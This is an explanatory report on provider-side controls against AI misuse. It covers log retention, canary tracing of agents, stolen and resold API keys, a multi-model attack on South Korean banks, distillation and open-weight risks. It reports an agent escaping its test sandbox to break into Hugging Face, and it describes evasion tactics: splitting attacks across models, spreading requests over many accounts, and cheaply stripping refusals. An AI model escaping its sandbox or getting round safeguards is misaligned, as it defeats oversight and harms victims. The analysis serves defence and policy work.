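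Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with a zero data retention arrangement.

The company that runs the model doesn't always keep the records. When customers use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores all the traffic for up to 30 days and doesn't share the text with Anthropic. AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. This protects customers' privacy better, but it would probably miss the intruder in the hospital's network, whose individual requests were unremarkable.

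Many customers accepted the reason for the rule but found it unworkable. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of their difficulties. A firm that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules restrict who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Another objection is that storing a month of a bank's requests creates a copy worth stealing.

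Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse across related interactions while preserving zero data retention. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar compromise.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's compromise is the arrangement mentioned earlier, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks.

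If a bank adopts it in full, its employees send requests to Fable as before, and the classifiers still check each one as it arrives. The system writes the requests and answers to a storage account that belongs to the bank. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these records for problems such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen a key. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the records. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the bank's security team retrieves and investigates. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no requests or answers, so the team must look them up in the bank's own records.

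OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, differs mainly in who learns of a flag. It sends OpenAI a narrow signal that indicates the type of activity but omits the text, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share them with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What automated systems can read | Who sees a flag |
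|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The company storing it; some customers can add their own | All traffic from the past 30 days | Approved reviewers at that company |
| Anthropic's older zero data retention | Nobody, apart from flagged text | Not applicable | Each request as it arrives | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on | The customer | The customer | A rolling window of traffic | The customer |
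| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI | The customer, if OpenAI stores the text | Related interactions | OpenAI receives a limited signal; the customer investigates |

Anthropic does not charge for its system, though customers pay their cloud company for the storage. They also lose the ability to have Anthropic process large batches of requests or run its hosted agents, because both require Anthropic to store data itself.

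The rollout is incomplete. Anthropic's system reached public beta by 25 November 2026. Pogorelec lists it as available through Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. But in early December, Anthropic was still telling security teams on Amazon Bedrock that they could not join its Cyber Verification Program until the system was available there. OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for businesses by the consultancy Convective.

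Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives eligible customers a temporary exemption while they wait, letting them use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. On Bedrock, AWS has set it to end on 31 December 2026. While the exemption lasts, the provider can't search a month of these customers' traffic, even though Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because checking requests one at a time was not enough.

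The exemption extends to some of the riskiest work. According to Anthropic, an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use all the models in the Cyber Verification Program without data retention, for internal purposes. A vetted team could therefore write exploits with Mythos and leave the provider almost no record. Most of these organisations are large and well known, which makes deliberate misuse less likely, but their credentials could still be stolen. Anthropic warns that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

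### When only the customer sees the flag

A customer is often the best judge of its own traffic. If monitoring software flags someone probing a bank's payment system, the bank can find out in minutes whether it ordered a test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask the bank. The bank's staff may also have clearance to read documents that no outsider should see. If a thief is using the bank's stolen API key, the bank has strong reasons to act, because the thief is spending its money and may be inside its network.

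This changes when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The head of security may be involved, or managers may have approved the project the software flagged. A company that finds an employee trying to make a weapon might quietly dismiss them to avoid publicity, and the employee could then open an account somewhere else. A provider that saw the flag could ban the person as well as the company's account, and could decide for itself whether to call the police.

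The provider may also miss attacks that involve several customers. Suppose a thief steals API keys from ten firms and sends a tenth of an attack through each. Every firm might see one minor alert and close it. An analyst who saw all ten alerts within a few hours would be much more suspicious. Anthropic designed its software to connect activity across accounts, but this will probably be harder if each firm's records sit in separate storage under separate encryption keys.

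The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not train classifiers on the customers' records. That protects the customers, but if the software misses an attack at one bank, Anthropic cannot use the text of that attack to protect other banks unless the first bank chooses to share it.

A firm that adopts the system has to staff a new queue of alerts, as Help Net Security points out. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's system, telling CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. He thought such systems were feasible but difficult to verify. A large bank already has people who investigate alerts around the clock, but a hospital with two security staff may leave its alerts unread.

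How much this matters depends on who is eligible. If customer-only review remains limited to banks and other regulated firms, few of them are likely to be fronts for criminals, and their regulators can inspect the records. It would be a poor arrangement for a newly registered company. OpenAI's limited signal partly helps because it lets the provider ask questions or suspend an account, but the provider still has to rely on the customer to say what the text contained.

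### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes a victim notices misuse before the provider finds it in its logs, but doesn't know whom to tell. An AI agent might harass people by email or flood a website with requests, perhaps because its owner set it up badly. The victim can see the messages or requests, and the model's provider has the account name in its logs, but nothing links what the victim sees to that account.

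In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its restricted environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. Chocron and colleagues point out that the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. The two companies identified the source only when their investigations connected.

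In a proposal first published in May 2026, Chocron and colleagues suggest planting a marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a shop's customers. The tracing would go as follows:

1. The shop reports the agent to an organisation authorised to make tracing requests, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That organisation replies to one of the agent's messages and includes a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
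3. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the provider's log.
4. The organisation sends the provider the code and the few minutes in which the agent must have read it.
5. The provider searches that part of its log, finds the session that contains the code, and identifies the account.

The provider can then warn the owner or suspend the account. It doesn't have to tell the victim who the owner is, and the police can use the normal legal process to get the name.

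A malicious owner could defeat a simple code by having another program rewrite every incoming message before the hosted model sees it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are features of the content rather than exact words. In a phone call, the canary might be an unusual combination of topic and tone. On a web page, it might be the subject, layout and style. The features must be ones the agent needs for its task, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at it, just as a scam agent would be less persuasive if it didn't know what its victim was talking about.

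Several features together can single out one session even if each is fairly common. Suppose each feature appears independently in one of every 100 requests, and the provider handled a million requests in the relevant period. Two features would match about 100 unrelated requests. All five features would match one in 10 billion, so a false match would be very unlikely. If the provider accepted any four of the five, to allow for some rewriting, it should still expect only about 0.05 false matches. Real features are likely to be related, which would make false matches more common.

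Chocron and colleagues tested the method on agents that communicate, browse the web and carry out cyber tasks. They report nearly perfect detection with exact codes when the owner isn't trying to hide. The semantic canaries still worked when an adversary rewrote the content, and the log search was practical at the scale of a large provider. These results support the central idea, but the method needs conditions that are easier to arrange in an experiment than in an investigation. Someone has to put content where the agent will read it and know roughly when that happens. An agent that breaks in and copies a database may leave before anyone can plant a marker.

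The method also requires the logs that privacy-conscious customers want to avoid. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps each request and answer for some time, along with a record of the account that sent the request. Under the older form of zero data retention, the provider would have no text to search. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text would be in the storage of the customer under investigation, and the provider might need a new automated way to search it for the marker.

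Even a successful trace leads only to an account, which belongs to another victim if the agent uses a stolen key. The same method could also unmask the owner of a harmless agent, such as one a journalist uses to investigate a company, so the proposal requires providers to authenticate the organisations that send requests, limit how many they send and keep records for audit.

Chocron and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents that reach a model through a vendor. This includes agents that use open-weight models on commercial hosts, since those hosts also have accounts and can keep logs. Agents that run a model on their owner's machines are outside the scope, because only the owner could search any logs containing the marker.

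## Where controls fail although the provider still runs the model

A provider that runs the model can refuse any request, but it can judge requests only by the account and the text sent through it. It normally assumes that the account holder is the one using the account, that each person has one account, that a harmful project will look harmful in the requests, and that closing the account ends the misuse. Each of these assumptions can be wrong even while the weights remain secure on the provider's machines.

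### When the account holder is not the user

An API key works for anyone who has a copy. Many companies send all their AI requests through a gateway, a program that holds a key for each of several model providers. Microsoft (2026) describes intruders who target these gateways and intercept the keys, so a single break-in can expose a company's accounts with several providers. In 2025 the cloud security firm Sysdig found more than a dozen proxy servers that used stolen credentials to pass other people's requests to services including OpenAI, AWS and Azure. It noted that this use can cost more than several hundred thousand dollars a month, which the victim has to pay or dispute.

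A thief also gets the victim's good reputation, and with it the higher spending cap that providers give established customers.

Other account holders share their access willingly. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers there who resell it. 안's Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026) reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to American models, and puts the price at 10 percent of the official one. Brokers who charge so little probably either pay less than full price themselves or have another source of income.

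One such source is the customers' own requests, which some proxies record and sell as training data, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. The German research centre CISPA tested proxy access to a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" and found that it answered 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 84 percent through Google's own API.

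Some people may use Claude without knowing it. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of passing their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own models' work. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic said that this exposed sensitive military and government information. If the accusation is true, the people who wrote those prompts had never agreed to Anthropic's terms and did not know that an American company was receiving their text.

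Resale weakens monitoring because it mixes many people's requests. Suppose 400 people share a reseller's account and one of them is planning burglaries. The provider sees one busy customer whose requests are mostly about code and homework. If the provider closes the account, the other 399 people lose access too, and the burglar can buy from another reseller. The reseller could probably tell its customers apart and ban only the burglar, but it has little reason to look.

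Providers can respond with the short-lived keys and physical login devices described earlier, and with checks on where requests come from. These measures inconvenience honest customers. A small firm may have to rewrite software that has run unattended for years, and an employee who travels abroad may be locked out of the account. Regional bans also make it easier for criminals to hide, because they force many harmless users, such as a programmer in Shenzhen who only wants help with a website, to go through brokers too.

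### When one user looks like many

Most limits apply to accounts, so a person with several accounts gets several allowances. In the earlier example of an attacker who tries 300 variations of a prompt, suspending the account after 20 refusals cut the chance of success from 95 percent to 18 percent. If the attacker spreads the attempts over 16 accounts, no account reaches 20 refusals, and the chance returns to 95 percent unless the provider notices that the accounts belong to the same person.

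Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that makes this kind of sharing and pooling easier. They define freeloading as turning the free access a provider offers through its own website or app into an API for other programs, against the provider's rules. Starting from 76 projects checked by hand, they searched GitHub and examined 5,181 repositories. They used a language model to trace how each program handled a request, then reviewed every project the model selected. The final collection has 513 projects with 1,588 inference paths, which are routes in the code that carry a request to a model and return the answer, across 64 services.

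Developers created 93 percent of the software projects in 2026, and the number created each month rose from 41 in July to 84 in October. About half of the projects use at least one of four free web services: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

Hou and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse. People get free access they aren't entitled to, for example by opening extra accounts or using someone else's. They exceed their allowance or use their access for something the provider never intended. They also pass their access on to others. One project turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a programming assistant, presumably at Chipotle's expense.

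Hou and colleagues found the terms of 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those 62 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices below. The counts in the table also include terms that restrict a practice only in some circumstances, such as when resale is for profit.

| Practice | What it means | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access | Software, rather than a person, sends prompts to the website or app | 57 |
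| Redistribution | The account holder supplies the model's answers to other people or programs | 50 |
| Limit circumvention | The user evades a quota or an access control | 49 |
| Account sharing | Someone else uses the account or its login | 48 |
| Multiple accounts | One person opens extra accounts or claims a free offer repeatedly | 35 |

The software can choose between accounts or rotate through them on 304 of the paths, or 19 percent, so a provider that looked only for rotating accounts would miss most of the freeloading.

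The study counts programs, so it doesn't measure how many people use them or how many requests they send. Half of the projects had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", while the ten most popular had 89 percent of all stars. Hou and colleagues also left out paid subscriptions and ordinary API keys, so their figures miss much of the resale market in China. Most freeloaders probably want cheap help with programming, but the counts don't show how many want to harm anyone.

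Other evidence suggests that duplicate accounts are common. Hou and colleagues cite the payment company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4 percent of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Abuse this common is easier to police than rarer kinds of misuse. If 74,000 of a provider's million sign-ups were abusive, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others would flag about 66,600 abusive sign-ups and 18,500 honest ones. Roughly four in five flags would be correct. The same detector would be useless for finding one weapon-maker among a million customers, because it would also flag about 20,000 honest ones.

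Controls can still harm the 18,500 honest people. A detector that looks for shared network addresses tends to flag students in the same dormitory and people who use a public library. Providers can ask for a phone number or a payment card instead, but some people have neither, and others use the free service because they don't want to identify themselves. A provider can also shrink the free allowance, but that hurts everybody who was using it properly.

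### When no single request or provider shows the whole

Attackers who divide a project into harmless-looking parts, as in the cases described earlier, can also choose which model gets each part. The most capable models tend to have the strictest safeguards, so attackers can give the difficult but innocent work to a strong model and the openly harmful work to a weaker one that doesn't refuse.

Suppose a misuser's project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a strong model would refuse only one of them. A weaker model refuses nothing but completes each step only half the time. If the misuser relies on the weaker model alone, the project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If the strong model does each of the nine harmless steps with a 95 percent success rate and the weaker model does the tenth, the project succeeds about 32 percent of the time, even though the strong model answers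 no harmful requests. But if the weaker model can do the refused step only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 3 percent, so strict safeguards help most around the steps that weaker models can't manage.

Attackers already combine models. Log files recovered from one campaign against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan show that the attackers used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the work. The best documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean banks.

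### The South Korean bank attacks

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that the attacks had affected 16 firms and roughly 100,000 people by 22 October. The main public evidence comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but nobody has confirmed who it was.

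The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates penetration testing. A security engineer had published it on GitHub earlier in the year, with a notice not to use it against real websites. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) explains that ARTEX connects to outside language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, for its reasoning.

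CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one server, where it found ARTEX and Chinese instructions for a model on how to carry out penetration tests. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that those instructions led to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held the attacker's Claude Code session histories. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can also run with other companies' models, and the attacker used it that way.

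| Model | Use in the attacks | Endpoint or private copy? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Main model behind ARTEX | Probably an endpoint, through a reseller |
| GLM-5.3, from Zhipu | Some of the Claude Code sessions | Unknown |
| Grok 4.6, from xAI | Some of the Claude Code sessions | Unknown |
| Claude, from Anthropic | Other Claude Code sessions, as far as the reports show | An endpoint, if Claude itself gave the answers, because Anthropic does not release its weights |

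The last row is uncertain because news reports often use "Claude" for both the program and the model. CrowdStrike names Claude as one of the models the attacker used. But Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that the published account doesn't identify which model ran the sessions that didn't use GLM or Grok. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions.

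Gating was the first control that could have blocked the attacker, because it applies when somebody opens an account. If the attacker did reach DeepSeek through a reseller, DeepSeek vetted at most the reseller. If the attacker was in China, as CrowdStrike suspects, and used Claude itself, Anthropic's regional ban also failed.

The provider could have applied conditions to each request during the attacks, but a bank testing its own defences might send much the same requests through ARTEX. Cost would hardly have mattered to someone who expected to sell tens of thousands of customer records.

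Monitoring was the control most likely to catch the attacker, because a genuine tester rarely works for many competing banks in the same fortnight. A provider that reviewed several days of requests together might have noticed this pattern before the attacker reached the later victims. The attacker also asked where people sell stolen Korean data. Security analysts also ask this, so the question would have justified a closer look at the account rather than an immediate ban. But the requests went to several companies, and DeepSeek may have seen them mixed with requests from the reseller's other customers.

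It isn't known whether any provider noticed. CrowdStrike found the chat histories because the attacker had left them in open folders, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the attacker had been more careful, investigators would have needed logs from the reseller and as many as four model providers. If the attacker was running a private copy of GLM, no provider would have had logs of those sessions.

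The banks' own security was another line of defence, one that didn't depend on any AI company. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on such attackers, told Moon that AI had done "all of it" for an unskilled person, but that weak security had let the attacks succeed. The developer of ARTEX has since stopped publishing its code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), but Bot Mutiny notes that versions based on the old code are still available.

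Providers could catch more of these divided attacks by telling each other about suspicious accounts. But a user whom one provider wrongly flags, such as a penetration tester, could then lose access to every major model in a day and would have to work out which company to appeal to. Providers could instead refuse more of the harmless-looking steps, but most of those refusals would affect programmers and security staff.

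### When the answers carry the capability away

In distillation, the answers themselves are what the misuser wants, as training material for a rival model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for each company:

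| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests focused on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of tools, programming |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, coordination of tools |

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges. Over two months, that would be about 11 requests a day, as many as an ordinary programmer might send. The campaigns therefore combined distillation with the earlier problem of one user who looks like many.

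OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using new methods to disguise them, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Taipei Times (2026). In June Anthropic told senators and the White House that the Chinese company Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts since April to access Claude, according to 안 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "中 알리바바, 허위계정 동원해 클로드 접근 시도"*. If that is right, fake accounts were still plentiful after Anthropic's February crackdown.

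These are the accusers' own counts, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded when TechInformed reported on the February allegations. Just Security, an American law and policy site, nevertheless treats the allegations as established and concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency didn't come from engineering alone. The figures support that conclusion less well for DeepSeek, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, although a small number of well-chosen answers can be valuable.

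The complaint also protects a commercial lead. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) presented the affair as a dispute over where theft ends and normal practice begins. The objection to "free-riding", that someone else profits from your investment, is fair but has little to do with public safety. According to ASIS International, a security association, a White House memo of April 2026 made both commercial and safety arguments, warning that foreign companies could undercut the American market with cheap imitations and strip out the original model's safeguards.

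The safety argument is plausible, since a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't come with Claude's classifiers. But the campaigns Anthropic described targeted reasoning and programming, and the published figures don't show how much dangerous ability the copies gained. It would help to know whether the copies can do harmful things that their developers could not have taught them anyway. Even if the motive is mostly commercial, opening thousands of accounts under false names would still be fraud.

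Anthropic responded by tightening account checks, sharing information with other laboratories and using classifiers that look for distillation. Providers also hide most of a model's reasoning, which has the drawbacks for customers described earlier. Bulk testing by researchers looks a lot like distillation, so a provider that slows down distillers will probably slow down researchers too.

### What a provider can still do afterwards

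A provider that discovers a stolen key can revoke it within minutes, and the thief has to steal another. It can also close a reseller's account or a whole group of linked accounts. The people behind them may return, but each time they need new accounts, and the provider knows more about how they behave. Late detection is harmful in these cases, but the provider can still use all its controls on the next request.

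A provider has less control when an attacker divides the work between models. Once somebody has linked the parts of the attack, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea, each provider can search its logs and close the accounts it finds. But ARTEX was built to work with different models, so an attacker who loses access to one can switch to another, and no provider can control a model that the attacker runs privately.

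Distillation leaves the provider with the least control. Closing 24,000 accounts doesn't remove anything from a model already trained on the answers they collected, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it. The provider can still protect its next model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A rival that relies on copying to keep up has to query each new model, which gives the provider more chances to catch it.

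## What is lost when the weights leave the developer

A provider that misses an attack through its API can still close the account, change a classifier or search its logs, because the attacker needs the provider's machines. The provider loses these options when the attacker has the weights and a computer large enough to run them.

### Four ways out

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It chooses the date, so it can test the model or change the training first. It can also offer the model through its own endpoint for a while, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days in autumn 2026.

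Under limited sharing, the developer gives copies of the weights to chosen recipients, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. If a recipient misbehaves, the authorities at least know where to start looking. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks they might stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had already made another copy.

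A leak starts when someone with legitimate access passes the weights on. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked when Stability AI was already planning to publish them, so the company mainly lost control of the timing. A developer that never meant to publish would lose much more, because it would have done nothing to prepare the model for use outside its API.

Outsiders, or insiders acting for them, can steal a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some defences, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years to build. The file is easy to move. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second.

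A thief has good reasons to keep the weights secret, since publishing them would alert the developer and give rivals the same model. Theft may therefore give only a few people access to the model, though they are probably more dangerous than the average downloader. It would also expose every capability the developer had chosen to restrict with safeguards outside the model. Whoever stole Claude Fable 5.2's weights, for instance, would have the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos customers.

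### The four levers in a private copy

Once the weights are on the user's machine, it no longer matters much how they got there.

| Lever | At the provider's endpoint | In a copy the user runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | The provider checks identity and purpose, and can close the account | Nobody checks the user after the download, and a ban has no effect |
| Conditions | The provider combines contract terms, trained refusals and classifiers, and can change them all | The classifiers are absent; trained limits last until someone removes them; a licence may still bind the user in law |
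| Cost | The provider sets prices, caps and rate limits, and a banned user has to pay for a new account | The user pays for hardware, electricity and set-up; only the speed of the hardware limits use |
| Monitoring | The provider keeps logs and can compare many requests and accounts | Only the user has logs; investigators depend on victims' computers and on the user's mistakes |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists investigating abuse and retiring a model among the powers the developer gives up when others run the model.

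The public also loses information. Most of what outsiders know about the misuse of Claude comes from Anthropic's own reports, which it could write because it had the logs. No company can write such a report about private copies, so published cases will tend to make hosted models look more dangerous, relative to private copies, than they are. The absence of reported misuse of an open-weight model is weak evidence that nobody is misusing it.

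### Why nobody can recall a copy

A downloaded copy of a model runs without a login or an internet connection, so the developer cannot switch it off or force a fix onto it. Attackers have no reason to install a fix voluntarily.

Even a developer that has kept its weights private would struggle to prove that it had destroyed them. Barnett points out that ordinary training makes many copies, because the model is spread across many chips and the developer saves intermediate versions. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still have no way to convince another government that the weights were gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

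People also alter the copies. They fine-tune a model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or build it into an agent, then upload the result for others to alter again. Toh and Jain argue that safety tests on the original therefore reveal little about the altered versions, which nobody has to test before using.

A lost model can become less harmful as it ages, depending on the type of harm. It becomes less useful to hackers as software makers gradually fix the flaws it can find, but a correct recipe for a toxin stays correct.

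### What travels with the weights

The limits that come from training, trained refusals and missing knowledge, are part of the weights and go wherever they go.

Removing a model's refusals takes little money or data. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with less than $200 of computing, and another team that needed only about a hundred examples. Researchers have done the same to a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but the provider could notice and withdraw the altered model.

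Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its customer letters could unknowingly end up with a model that refuses less often.

Recent models have not done much better. TechInformed reported that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the newer model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4 percent after a simple bypass. The requests covered chemical, biological and cyber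 attacks. Behind an API, a classifier that checks the model's answers would have given the provider a second chance to stop the harmful ones.

Gaps in a model's knowledge should last longer, as the research on filtering training data suggested. OpenAI used some techniques of this sort in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This result is reassuring about those models, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the techniques and how much to the models' modest abilities.

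### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried leaving knowledge out of a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in cybersecurity, the field where this is hardest. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

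| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version kept about 83 percent of the uncut version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

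This is probably because hacking uses skills the developer wants to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more training across hundreds of kinds of work, including programming. A model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs also gets better at exploiting them. And since K3.1 Pro starts from K3, the cuts presumably affected only the added training and left whatever K3 had already learned.

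The cuts narrowly met Moonshot's stated aim. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on this test, and the released one does not, so an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained little. The test didn't measure how easily somebody could train the missing skill back in. Plenty of hacking material is public, and anyone can now fine-tune K3.1 Pro on it, which may soon restore the lost 9.5 points. Filtering will probably work better in biology, because a model can be very good at programming without having read much virology.

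### When another model will answer

Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek raises the question of how much companies that keep their weights achieve by controlling their endpoints. If an endpoint refuses to write an exploit that an open-weight model can write just as well, the user can turn to that model, so the refusal only delays the user. On this view, endpoint controls are useful only until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

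This is right only if an equally capable open-weight model appears soon, the model does what the endpoint refused, and the refused user is able and willing to switch. The evidence on refusals makes the second condition fairly safe to assume. The other two depend on the ability in question and on the user.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December 2026 the gap had widened to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for the substitution argument, because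 it measures how long that level of ability was available only from companies that kept their weights. Open-weight models had still not matched Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete. The Decoder reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

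| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, when its weights came out in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, when its weights came out in December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Overall performance | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
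| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some of the apparent catching up isn't real. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so a model may do better on a public test than on unfamiliar work. The true gap could be some months longer than the headline figures. The gap isn't clearly shrinking this year either, as an earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months.

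An average is also a poor guide to any particular danger. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the leading closed models on general tests, but on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real flaws, it failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, interpreted the result as a sign that alarm over open-weight models might exceed the threat.

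Within weeks, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. In Z.ai's own comparison on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. According to its *Open-weight models* page, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before the fixes had reached users. A lab that targets one ability can evidently close the gap in that ability much faster than the average suggests.

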